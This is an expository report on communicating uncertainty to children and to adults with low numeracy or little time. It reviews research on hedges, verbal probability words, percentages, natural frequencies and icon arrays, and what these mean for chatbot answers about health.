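# Communicating uncertainty to people who cannot interpret hedges

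## What would it take for a hedge to calibrate someone's trust?

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". People use hedges to show how far a statement can be relied on, and chatbots now produce them too. A hedge helps only listeners who can interpret it, and many may not be able to. Research on this problem is spread across the psychology of judgement, studies of how children decide whom to believe, and experiments with people who use AI systems.

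Suppose a nine-year-old with a cough asks a chatbot whether she can have another spoonful of the syrup in the bathroom cabinet, two hours after the last one. The reply reads: "I'm not sure, but one more spoonful is probably fine." An adult who is used to medicines might go and read the label. The girl may simply hear a yes. For the opening words to protect her, four links have to hold:

1. The system's uncertainty tracks its errors. It is higher, on the whole, when the answer is wrong than when the answer is right.
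2. The wording tracks the uncertainty. Hedges appear where uncertainty is high and stay away where it is low.
3. The listener reads the wording as meant. She takes "I'm not sure" as a remark about the chance of error, and not as good manners, and she puts that chance roughly where it belongs.
4. The listener changes what she does. She asks a parent, reads the label or leaves the bottle alone.

If any one of these steps fails, the hedge is of little use. A girl who understands the hedge but is home alone and can't make sense of the label is hardly better off than one who missed it.

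A language model's uncertainty can be measured. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) computed it from the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) define it by behaviour, so that a model is uncertain of an answer if it would be likely to give a conflicting one when asked again. They argue that a model's wording can match this internal uncertainty even if the model cannot reliably tell when it is wrong. Such a model can plainly state a false answer because its internal uncertainty is low, which they call an honest mistake.

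Users normally see only the prose, not these numbers. In a toy example from Steyvers and colleagues, a model's internal confidence in its answer is 0.46, but a person who reads only its explanation gives the answer a 0.95 chance of being right. The gap alone doesn't show whether the wording failed to express the doubt or the reader missed it.

### Calibration, discrimination and reliance

Speaker calibration is the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, describe the well-calibrated person as confident when informed and hesitant when not. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the average level of trust. A speaker can be calibrated without it, as in Yona and colleagues' example of a hypothetical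 system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone identify the wrong answers.

A listener's trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the real chance that an answer is correct. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea to research on workers who had to decide when to rely on the automated systems they operated. In that research, trust counts as calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. If the girl with the cough believes the chatbot because it is friendly, her trust is not calibrated even if the chatbot happens to be right, because she would have trusted it just as much if it had been wrong.

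Reliance is what a user does with an answer. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. They note that someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. They also warn against judging reliance by results alone, because a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well without telling good answers from bad ones.

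Underreliance makes people miss correct answers, even when it looks like harmless caution. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) followed teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams passed up correct AI advice on 3.9% of the occasions when it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out right. The two percentages have different bases, so they don't show exactly how much worse one error was than the other.

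### Judging the speaker instead of the claim

The girl asked because she cannot work out for herself whether a second spoonful is safe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the general difficulty the novice/expert problem. A novice has no opinions in the field, or none she trusts enough to rely on, so she can't use them to test an expert's claim. She can instead look for signs that the speaker is likely to be right. Goldman considers how the speaker argues, whether other experts agree, the speaker's credentials and conflicts of interest, and the speaker's track record, which he thinks may be the best sign.

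A novice can judge a speaker's track record only from answers the novice can eventually check. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in 2130, which ordinary people can't assess today but will be able to confirm when it happens. Many medical answers can't be checked this way, because a child's cough usually clears up whatever medicine the child takes. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, similarly point out that children are always newcomers to some subject, and that newcomers lack both the history with a speaker and the independent knowledge of the truth that they would need to track the speaker's accuracy.

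Children tend to accept information from some people and not from others, which psychologists call selective trust. In the classic experiment, described in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. When both then name something new, preschoolers tend to believe the one who was right before. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* reports that this selectivity starts at about age three, but cautions that young children may be judging the person rather than the quality of the information.

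When listeners don't know a speaker's track record, they often rely on how sure the speaker sounds, which is called the confidence heuristic. Thomas and McFadyen first proposed it as a theory, and *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) sets out its assumptions that speakers express confidence in proportion to what they know and that speaker and listener want the same outcome. Two friends choosing between restaurants meet both conditions, so a friend who has heard nothing about either place does well to follow the one who sounds sure. A used-car dealer and a customer want different outcomes, so the dealer's confidence is a poor guide for the customer.

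Pulford and colleagues tested this on pairs of people who earned money by agreeing on the right item, when only one partner had good evidence about which item was right. The better-informed partner tended to be more confident and to prevail. The effect was about as strong over instant messaging as face to face, which suggests that it depends mostly on words rather than on voice or posture. That matters for chatbots, whose users mostly have only text to go on.

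Trusting confident speakers works only to the extent that their confidence reflects their knowledge. *Own and others’ confidence in social information use* concludes that following confident people can be justified in cooperative settings but exposes the listener to anyone who fakes confidence. Goldman is similarly wary of quick, smooth replies, since coaching can produce them without expertise. A chatbot can cause the same problem without faking anything, if its prose is equally fluent when it is right and when it is wrong. A heuristic that works well among friends will then mislead people, and it may most mislead young children, who favour confident speakers from early on.

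Children also judge a speaker's accuracy by how much the speaker tells them. Bernard and colleagues had children aged 4 to 11 listen to two puppets, one of which said that "a dibleur is a dibleur" while the other said that a dibleur is a bird. The word is made up, so nobody could know whether the second claim was true, but 98 of 114 children picked the second puppet as the better explainer. They rejected the more talkative puppet when its claims were plainly false. If children judge chatbots the same way, they will prefer a detailed wrong answer to a short, uncertain one whenever they can't see the mistake.

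### A hundred answers

In this invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers. It hedges 30 of them, of which 15 are right and 15 wrong. It states the other 70 plainly, and 63 of those are right and 7 wrong. Overall, 78 are right and 22 are wrong. Assume that a listener who checks an answer always finds out the truth.

| What the listener does | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Answers checked |
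| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the hedge | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects every hedged answer | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Checks every hedged answer | 7 | 0 | 30 |
| Stops trusting the system altogether | 0 | 78 | 0 |

Ignoring the hedge and rejecting every hedged answer both lead to 22 mistakes, because hedged answers here are right exactly half the time. The two policies lead to different kinds of mistakes, though. The difference hardly matters in a pub quiz, but with cough syrup, acting on a wrong answer may do far more harm than passing up a right one, in which case rejecting hedged answers is the better policy.

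Checking the hedged answers works better than either, if checking takes little effort. The listener catches 15 errors in 30 checks, whereas among the plain answers she would need ten checks to catch one. A good hedge is useful in practice because it shows her which answers to check, so it helps much less if she can't or won't check them. If she gives up on the system, she avoids every error but loses 78 good answers, which is worthwhile only if errors do serious harm or she has somewhere better to ask.

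In this example, someone with calibrated trust would be about 50% confident in a hedged answer and 90% confident in a plain one. Someone who was 78% confident in every answer would be right on average but would not distinguish hedged answers from plain ones.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the hedge is worth. In odds form:

odds of error after the hedge = odds of error before × P(hedge | wrong) / P(hedge | right)

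Before a reader knows whether an answer is hedged, the odds that it is wrong are 22 to 78. The hedge appears in 15 of the 22 wrong answers (68%) and 15 of the 78 right ones (19%). Dividing the first share by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Multiplying 22/78 by that ratio gives even odds, so a hedged answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, up from 22%. The hedge is missing from 7 of the 22 wrong answers and 63 of the 78 right ones, a ratio of about 0.39, so an unhedged answer has a 10% chance of being wrong.

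These invented figures are plausible for a real model. A common score for discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example scores 0.74. In the literature that Yona and colleagues reviewed, models' own confidence signals mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

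If the chatbot hedges all 100 answers, the probability of a hedge is 1 for both wrong and right answers. The ratio of those probabilities is 1, so the odds of error stay at 22 to 78. The same happens if the chatbot hedges a random 30% of its answers, because 0.3 divided by 0.3 is also 1. Hedges can move the odds only if they are more or less frequent on wrong answers than on right ones. Goldman uses the same algebra to show that a second expert who would echo the first just as readily if the claim were false adds nothing to the case for it.

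A constant hedge can only show a newcomer who thought the system never erred that errors happen, and a standing warning such as "AI can make mistakes" can do no more. This might lower her general trust to a sensible level, but it can't help her decide about the syrup in particular.

The ratio of 3.5 describes the chatbot's habits, which the listener can't observe directly. To use the hedge, she needs some idea of how often it accompanies mistakes, either from experience or because someone told her. A child who has come across the phrase only twice has no such idea. If she takes it for politeness, the ratio she assumes is close to 1, and a well-placed hedge gives her no more information than one attached to every answer. Adults can have this problem too, since they differ widely over what even a word like "likely" means.

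### Who the listeners are

This report is about young children, older children, and adults with low numeracy (skill with numbers, including percentages and risks), low literacy or little time. Many of them already use AI. Among British 8- to 17-year-olds, 56% say they use it, rising to 66% at ages 16 and 17, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom reported by the news site Digit.fyi. Ofcom (2026) found that few children questioned the accuracy of AI tools and that many did not seem to distinguish one tool from another. A child who doesn't distinguish between tools will have trouble learning how often each one is right.

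*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found in a survey of 3,488 people that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose and 22% for information about treatments. Health use is more common among college graduates (44%) than among people with a high-school education or less (23%), but 23% is still many people. Education is only a rough proxy for numeracy or literacy, so the survey can't show how many users struggle with either. Haste is easier to document, since most people who had asked a chatbot about health said they wanted quick and immediate advice (KFF, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026).

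It is hard to tell how many people check what a chatbot tells them. In a KFF poll reported by the news outlet TribLive, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice followed up with a professional, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of online crowd workers in which only 12 of the 63 who got health information from chatbots had cross-checked it, while 30 had followed the advice. Seeing a professional is different from cross-checking a fact, and 63 people is a small sample, but neither survey supports a design that relies on everyone to check. Young people often have nobody else looking at the advice they get. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* estimates that 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults, about 8 million people,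 have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that about 5 million of them told nobody.

Other people may not always be able to interpret a hedge either. Birch and colleagues describe an experiment by Tenney and colleagues in which adults under mental load believed whichever witness sounded most confident overall, as 5- and 6-year-olds did. A well-educated parent with a sick child at two in the morning may interpret "I'm not sure, but" no better than a young child would.

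## What do people take words such as "likely" and "possibly" to mean?

The simplest way to find out how someone reads a probability word is to ask for a number. Comparing that number with what the writer meant is harder, because few writers define their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, is an exception. Its reports use seven standard words or phrases for probability and include a table that gives a range for each. For example, "likely" means a probability above 66%, and "very likely" means one above 90%. Because the IPCC defines these terms, psychologists have often used its sentences to test how people interpret them.

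Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 13 IPCC sentences containing words such as "likely" to 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. For each sentence, participants moved a slider to the probability they thought the IPCC authors had in mind, then gave the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could click to open the IPCC's table of the probability range for each phrase. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to the phrase in each sentence, which was the IPCC's own range for one group and a narrower range for the other.

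In the results below, "words only" combines the group that had no table with the group that could click to see it.

| Phrase | What the IPCC means | Median reading, words only | Median reading, number beside the word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

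Most interpretations were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and the gap was widest for "very unlikely". Half the people who saw only words took it to mean a chance of about one in three or more, though the IPCC meant less than one in ten. The median interpretation was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

Participants also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them read "very likely" as less than 70%. Among those who saw only words, 64% put at least some of the phrases in the wrong order, for example by giving "unlikely" a lower number than "very unlikely". Each person's readings stayed much the same from one sentence to the next, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People apparently have fairly stable meanings for these words, but the meanings differ from person to person. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not account for the differences.

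A campus in Illinois is a narrow sample, so Budescu and other colleagues repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages in a 2014 study. Its 25 samples gave almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences, and in every sample the public read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*).

### Are the readers wrong, or the definitions?

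The disagreement may be partly the fault of the IPCC's table, since the IPCC has no authority over what "very likely" means in ordinary English. The table limits the phrase to the top tenth of the scale, so a reader who disagrees can hardly do so in any direction except towards 50%. Budescu thinks that the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much too narrow and extreme compared with everyday use. He and his colleagues drew new boundaries from the meanings that American participants gave the phrases, then tested them on British and Australian readings. About 40% of the readings fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

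Better definitions help, but even definitions taken from ordinary usage did not match most interpretations. No single set of boundaries can fit everyone, because people disagree about what the words mean.

Translation adds to the disagreement. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked students in London and in Jinan, China, what number best matched each IPCC phrase. The Chinese students' median answer was 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely". The IPCC's Chinese report had translated "unlikely" with a word that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. With a corrected translation, only 6% of the Chinese students put all seven phrases in the intended order.

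Only 37% of the British students got the order right, even though they were not working from a translation. Among people the researchers approached in a London park, 20% did. One woman was overheard deciding to give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive. A weak or hurried reader could easily make the same mistake, and a chatbot that used the phrase would have no way of detecting it.

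### Putting the number beside the word

Printing the number next to the phrase reduces misreading but still leaves a lot of it. In the Illinois experiment, the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's ranges dropped from 53% to 41%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that average agreement with the guidelines in the international study rose from 27% to 40%.

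Wintle and colleagues ran a larger comparison of formats, using phrases from a standard that American intelligence agencies follow. The standard's ranges don't overlap, unlike the IPCC's. For example, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20% and "likely" means 55 to 80%. The 924 participants, mostly Australians who had signed up for news of a research project, read eight statements from intelligence reports. A control group saw only the words. The others could see the range by clicking a link, by holding the mouse over the phrase, or in brackets after the phrase, depending on the format.

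The main measure was overlap, which is the width shared by the reader's range and the official range, divided by the span the two cover together. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the ranges share 10 percentage points out of a span of 19, so the overlap is 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
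| --- | --- | --- |
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Number on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Number in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over helped little, partly because only about half the people who had them ever used them. Those who did opened the table for an average of two statements out of eight. These participants had volunteered for a study about what the words meant, and most of the time they still didn't look. A child or a tired parent using a chatbot is unlikely to look more often, so explaining the chatbot's confidence words on a help page, though easy, would probably help little.

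Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that adding a probability phrase to a numeric range neither helped nor hurt readers' interpretation. Their 1,202 participants read a forecast about a thousand displaced civilians that used a phrase from NATO's scale, the matching range, or both. Best estimates fell inside NATO's range for 40% of the people given the phrase alone, 69% of those given the range alone, and 69% of those given both. Because the participants were online panel members, the study can't settle whether numbers alone suit people who struggle with them.

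In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, 23% of the people who saw only a word answered exactly 50%, whether the word was "likely" or "unlikely". Among people who were shown a number, 6% or less did so. The wording may partly explain this, since the forecast was about whether *half* the civilians would survive, and "half" was the only quantity the words-only group saw. But 11% of that group gave about 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimates. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people cannot turn a probability word into a number.

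If they are right, then some of the apparent misreading in all these studies is really difficulty answering the question. A person might understand "unlikely" well enough to leave an umbrella at home and still not know what percentage to attach to it. Mandel and Irwin found no sign that the people who answered 50% were less numerate than the rest, although this difficulty would presumably be most common among people who are bad with numbers.

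In both experiments, more numerate people interpreted the words more in line with the official ranges, though the correlations were modest, at roughly 0.2 to 0.25. The people who most need a clear signal were therefore somewhat less likely to understand the words as intended. Neither study specifically recruited people with low numeracy or literacy, so the results may well overstate how closely the public's interpretations match the official ranges.

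### Average readings, and the spread behind them

Official scales leave out most of the hedges that people and chatbots use in conversation. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled earlier studies to list 115 expressions and the average probability people take each to mean, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Some of the expressions are below.

| Expression | Average reading | Number of ratings |
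| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 782 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 1,079 |
| Probable | 0.68 | 2,311 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 2,227 |
| I think it's | 0.63 | 96 |
| I'm not certain, but it could be | 0.56 | 96 |
| I'm not sure, but it may be | 0.53 | 96 |
| I could be wrong, but I think it's | 0.53 | 96 |
| Possible | 0.46 | 2,663 |
| Maybe | 0.45 | 670 |
| Not sure | 0.42 | 96 |
| Possibly | 0.38 | 447 |
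| Unlikely | 0.20 | 1,752 |
| Very unlikely | 0.12 | 1,304 |

The figures for conversational hedges need some care because they come from a single study, in which 96 raters used a scale from 1 to 7. Duan and colleagues converted that scale to run from 0 to 1. Raters put "I'm not sure, but it may be" just above the middle of the seven-point scale, which converts to 0.53, but none of them said it meant a 53% chance. They may equally have chosen that point because the phrase told them very little. Mixing methods also produces strange results elsewhere in the list, where "absolutely certain" (0.92) ranks below "certain" (0.96).

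With that caution, the table gives a rough reading of the chatbot's reply about the cough syrup, "I'm not sure, but one more spoonful is probably fine." Duan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who met two probability terms in one statement tended to average them. The average of "not sure" (0.42) and "probable" (0.68) is 0.55, so a typical adult might take the reply to mean that the spoonful is only slightly more likely to be safe than not. That is an alarming thing to tell a nine-year-old about medicine, but the reply doesn't sound alarming, and it is far from clear that a child would average the terms like this.

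An average can also describe a reading that hardly anyone holds. For "likely", one of the studies behind the list reported an interquartile range of 0.55 to 0.85, so the middle half of the readings spanned 30 percentage points, with a quarter lower and a quarter higher.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies by Mosteller and Youtz, in which readings of "possible" fell into two clusters, one near zero and one near 50%. Some people evidently take the word to mean "it can't be ruled out" and others "it could go either way". The average was about 37%, but a writer who uses "possible" for a 37% chance will be misunderstood by both groups.

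Speakers seldom notice that others interpret these words differently. Everyone assumes that everyone else uses them in the same way, which Budescu and colleagues call an illusion of communication. In conversation, a puzzled look or a follow-up question might expose the misunderstanding. A chatbot usually can't see a puzzled look, and users who are sure they understood have no reason to ask a question.

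### What a hedge conveys besides a probability

Verbal probabilities convey more than an imprecise number. Two phrases can stand for the same number and still lead people to think and act differently, so replacing a phrase with a precise number does not fully solve the problem.

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes, as the psychologists Teigen and Brun showed in the 1990s. "There is a chance of a flood" draws attention to the flood happening, while "a flood is unlikely" draws attention to its not happening, even if both speakers have 20% in mind. When people are asked to complete the sentence "There is a chance of a flood, because…", they tend to give a reason for a flood, such as heavy rain. When the sentence is "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because…", they tend to give a reason against one.

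*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one of them, 481 British residents saw either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They gave the two phrases similar average probabilities, 24% and 19%. Yet 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the event might not happen, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility".

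The phrases also changed what people thought of the science. Participants imagined a panel discussion in which one climate scientist talked about a temperature rise of 3°C. When the scientist called it "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, but only 22% did when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility". In a later experiment, 802 people read an IPCC projection and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". In some of the experiments, people also judged the "unlikely" forecast to rest on weaker evidence. So readers may think a writer means "we don't have much evidence" when the writer means "we have good evidence that the chance is low".

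These effects were weak or absent for some rainfall forecasts and for temperature rises larger than participants already expected. In the experiment with 802 people, the wording did not affect how concerned participants were. All of these findings concern climate forecasts, so it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that the same effects occur when a chatbot talks about medicine or homework.

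There is some evidence that people's decisions depend on whether a phrase emphasizes that something may happen or that it may not. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". Wintle and colleagues mention a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probabilities.

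The girl with the cough could be told "It's unlikely that another spoonful would hurt you" or "There's a small chance that another spoonful would hurt you." Both express about the same probability, but the first prompts her to think of reasons why nothing will happen, and works almost as permission. A designer who checked only that the phrase matched the right percentage would miss this difference.

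Weber and Hilton found in 1990 that people take a phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes something very bad, and Harris and colleagues cite later work that found the same. "A small chance" of going blind sounds more likely than "a small chance" of a headache. The reading also depends on how common people believe the event to be, so even one careful reader won't always give a word the same number. The effect of severity might make warnings about serious harm slightly more effective than the average readings suggest, but only for listeners who know that the outcome is serious. A child may not know what too much cough syrup does.

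One explanation of this severity effect is politeness. People soften bad news, so a patient whose doctor says "you may possibly need an operation" might reasonably suspect that the doctor is being kind and that the operation is almost certain. Psychologists including Juanchich and Sirota have studied hedges as politeness. On this view, the listener notices the hedge but attributes it to tact rather than to uncertain evidence. Speakers do choose probability words partly for social reasons. Juanchich and colleagues report that people more often called a 30% chance "unlikely" when correcting someone who had said 50%, and "a chance" when correcting someone who had said 10%.

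Parents often hedge to be polite. A parent who says "I'm not sure that's a good idea" means no, and "I think you've had enough biscuits" means the child can't have more. A child may correctly learn from such sentences that "I'm not sure" and "I think" soften a firm opinion. When she reads the same words in a chatbot's answer, where they are supposed to report a chance of error, she may well treat the answer as settled. Printing a number beside the words might help, since hardly anyone uses percentages to be polite, but the studies described here didn't test this.

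### "Very likely" in a chatbot's answer

The speakers discussed so far, whether individuals or panels of scientists, had a definite meaning in mind. When a language model says "very likely", the phrase could mean either the probability the model gives when asked to define it or how often the model is right when it uses it. Research from 2026 suggests that these two numbers can differ widely.

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, from small open ones to large commercial systems such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability words. The models' averages followed people's quite closely and were in the same order, but they were generally somewhat higher, for words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" as well as for "likely". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average, against 37 for people. Differences of this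 size in how models and people define the words would cause only moderate trouble.

Duan and colleagues found much larger gaps for the second kind of meaning. They instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to include uncertainty phrases in its answers, then calculated which number for each phrase best predicted whether the answers were correct. Here are some of the values for a set of science exam questions, beside the average human readings.

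| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Average human reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |

These values are not simple success rates. The method pulls the values of similar phrases towards each other, and it can be inaccurate when a phrase is rare. It gave plain "likely" a value of zero, which is hard to take literally. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it was choosing from a list of phrases that the researchers supplied. The figures are best treated as an example of what can go wrong, not as a guide to current chatbots.

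Suppose, for example, that the fitted values are a model's true success rates, and that the model marks 100 answers "very likely" and 100 "I think". A reader who takes the words in the usual way expects about 15 errors among the "very likely" answers and 37 among the "I think" answers. She has time to check only one group, so she sensibly checks the "I think" answers. She finds 29 errors there and misses 64 among the "very likely" answers.

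This reader understood the hedges as a good listener should, but they led her to check the safer answers instead of the dangerous ones. Someone who ignored the wording and checked 100 of the 200 answers at random would have caught about 46 errors. Even people who misread the IPCC's "very likely" as less than 70% would have been closer to the truth here than the average reader.

Putting a number beside a phrase such as "very likely" would help a reader only if the number came from a record of how often that particular system is right when it uses the phrase. If the number came from a dictionary of human usage, "very likely (85%)" would make the reader more confident in a mistaken interpretation. Duan and colleagues found that values fitted to one model carried over only partly to others, so a user who had learned how often one chatbot is right when it says "very likely" could not safely assume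 the same of another.

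## Are percentages, frequencies and pictures easier to understand than words?

A chatbot that has a record of how often it is right could say "there's a 30% chance that this is wrong", which would avoid arguments about what "probably" means. But listeners can still interpret a percentage differently, because speakers often don't say what it is a percentage of. For example, "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" is about a single day and doesn't name the set of cases behind the number, which statisticians call the reference class. Listeners have to supply their own reference class, and they don't all choose the same one.

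### Thirty per cent of what?

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what that forecast means. People chose the best and the worst of three interpretations: that it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region. Meteorologists mean the first, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10.

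About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose "days", a quarter chose "time" and a few chose "region". In the four European cities, only between a fifth and a third chose "days", the correct reading, and people most often picked it as the worst of the three. "Time" was the most popular choice there. One respondent in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". When explaining the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

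The "time" and "region" readings remove the uncertainty about whether it will rain. If it is going to rain for 30% of the time, then it is certainly going to rain. Yet the reading people chose made little difference to what they said they would do. On average, those who chose "days" said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". People can evidently misread a percentage and still make much the same decision, at least about whether to take an umbrella.

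The answers people can choose from affect the result. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a 1980 American study by Murphy and others, in which 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, chose from longer and more careful descriptions. Only 3% chose "time" and 3% chose "area", but 56% wrongly took the forecast to be about rain somewhere in the area rather than at any one point. In the five cities, people who had spent more of their lives with such forecasts were only slightly more likely to read them correctly (a correlation of 0.2). According to *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*, the psychologist Susan Joslyn, who later questioned 450 American college students, said that only about half of people know the standard meaning.

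Patients can also misunderstand what a percentage refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem. Many of them thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their sexual encounters. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, and once he put it that way, patients seemed less anxious.

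Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always stating the reference class, for example by adding that it rains in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this forecast. The advice is sensible, but their survey didn't test it. Some Italian websites already carried such explanations, with little visible effect on the answers in Milan, perhaps because few people had read them.

### Counting cases

A natural frequency states a probability as a count of cases, such as "3 of every 10 patients". This makes the reference class hard to leave out, because the writer has to say what is being counted. It also makes some calculations much easier, as in a standard problem about breast cancer screening.

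Here is the problem in percentages. Of the women aged 40 who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. If a woman has cancer, there is an 80% chance that her mammogram will be positive. If she doesn't, there is still a 9.6% chance of a positive result. A woman tests positive. How likely is she to have cancer? Bayes' rule gives:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

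The same problem can be stated in natural frequencies. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 who don't have cancer, about 95 also test positive. So about 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer, which is again about 7.8%.

Many people guess far too high when given percentages, and one common explanation is that they forget how rare the disease is. Counts make this harder to forget because the 8 and the 95 come from the same 1,000 women and already reflect the rarity. Whole numbers alone don't have this effect. A leaflet that said "80 of every 100 women with cancer" and "96 of every 1,000 women without it" would still leave the reader to account for the rarity.

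People solve Bayesian reasoning problems much more often when the numbers are given as natural frequencies rather than probabilities, but most still fail. In McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of 35 studies, an average of 4% of people found the right answer from probabilities and 24% from natural frequencies, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Success rates in individual studies ranged from zero to about 90%, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular group will do.

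Weber and colleagues found that many of the people who went wrong had turned the counts back into percentages and then got the harder calculation wrong. They blame habits learned in school, where pupils mostly calculate with probabilities. That may well be true of students, but it can't explain much about people who never learned to calculate with probabilities. Weber and colleagues also cite evidence that children do better with natural frequencies. But natural frequencies take some skill with numbers too, and among college students they have mainly helped the more numerate.

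People in all of these studies had to do a harder task than a chatbot needs to give them. The 76% who fail can't combine three numbers into a fourth. A chatbot can do that arithmetic itself and report only the result, such as "3 of every 10 answers like this one are wrong." Probably far more than 24% of adults would understand that sentence, but the meta-analysis can't show how many.

### Pictures of the same numbers

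An icon array is a grid of small figures, shaded to show how many cases have a given outcome. For the mammogram problem, a grid of 1,000 figures could shade the 103 women who test positive, with the 8 of them who have cancer in black and the other 95 in grey. The reader can see without dividing anything that most women who test positive don't have cancer. For a chatbot's answer, a row of ten figures with three shaded would be enough to show a 30% chance.

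Weber and colleagues list icon arrays among several kinds of picture that have improved people's answers to problems like the mammogram one, but they note an experiment in which pictures didn't help. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people also reasoned better when they could move the information around on cards, whether it was given as percentages or natural frequencies.

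Reading pictures of data takes a separate skill, which psychologists call graph literacy. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* warns that even educated people may struggle with graphs as well as with probabilities. Icon arrays should therefore be most useful to people who are weak with numbers but can follow a simple chart.

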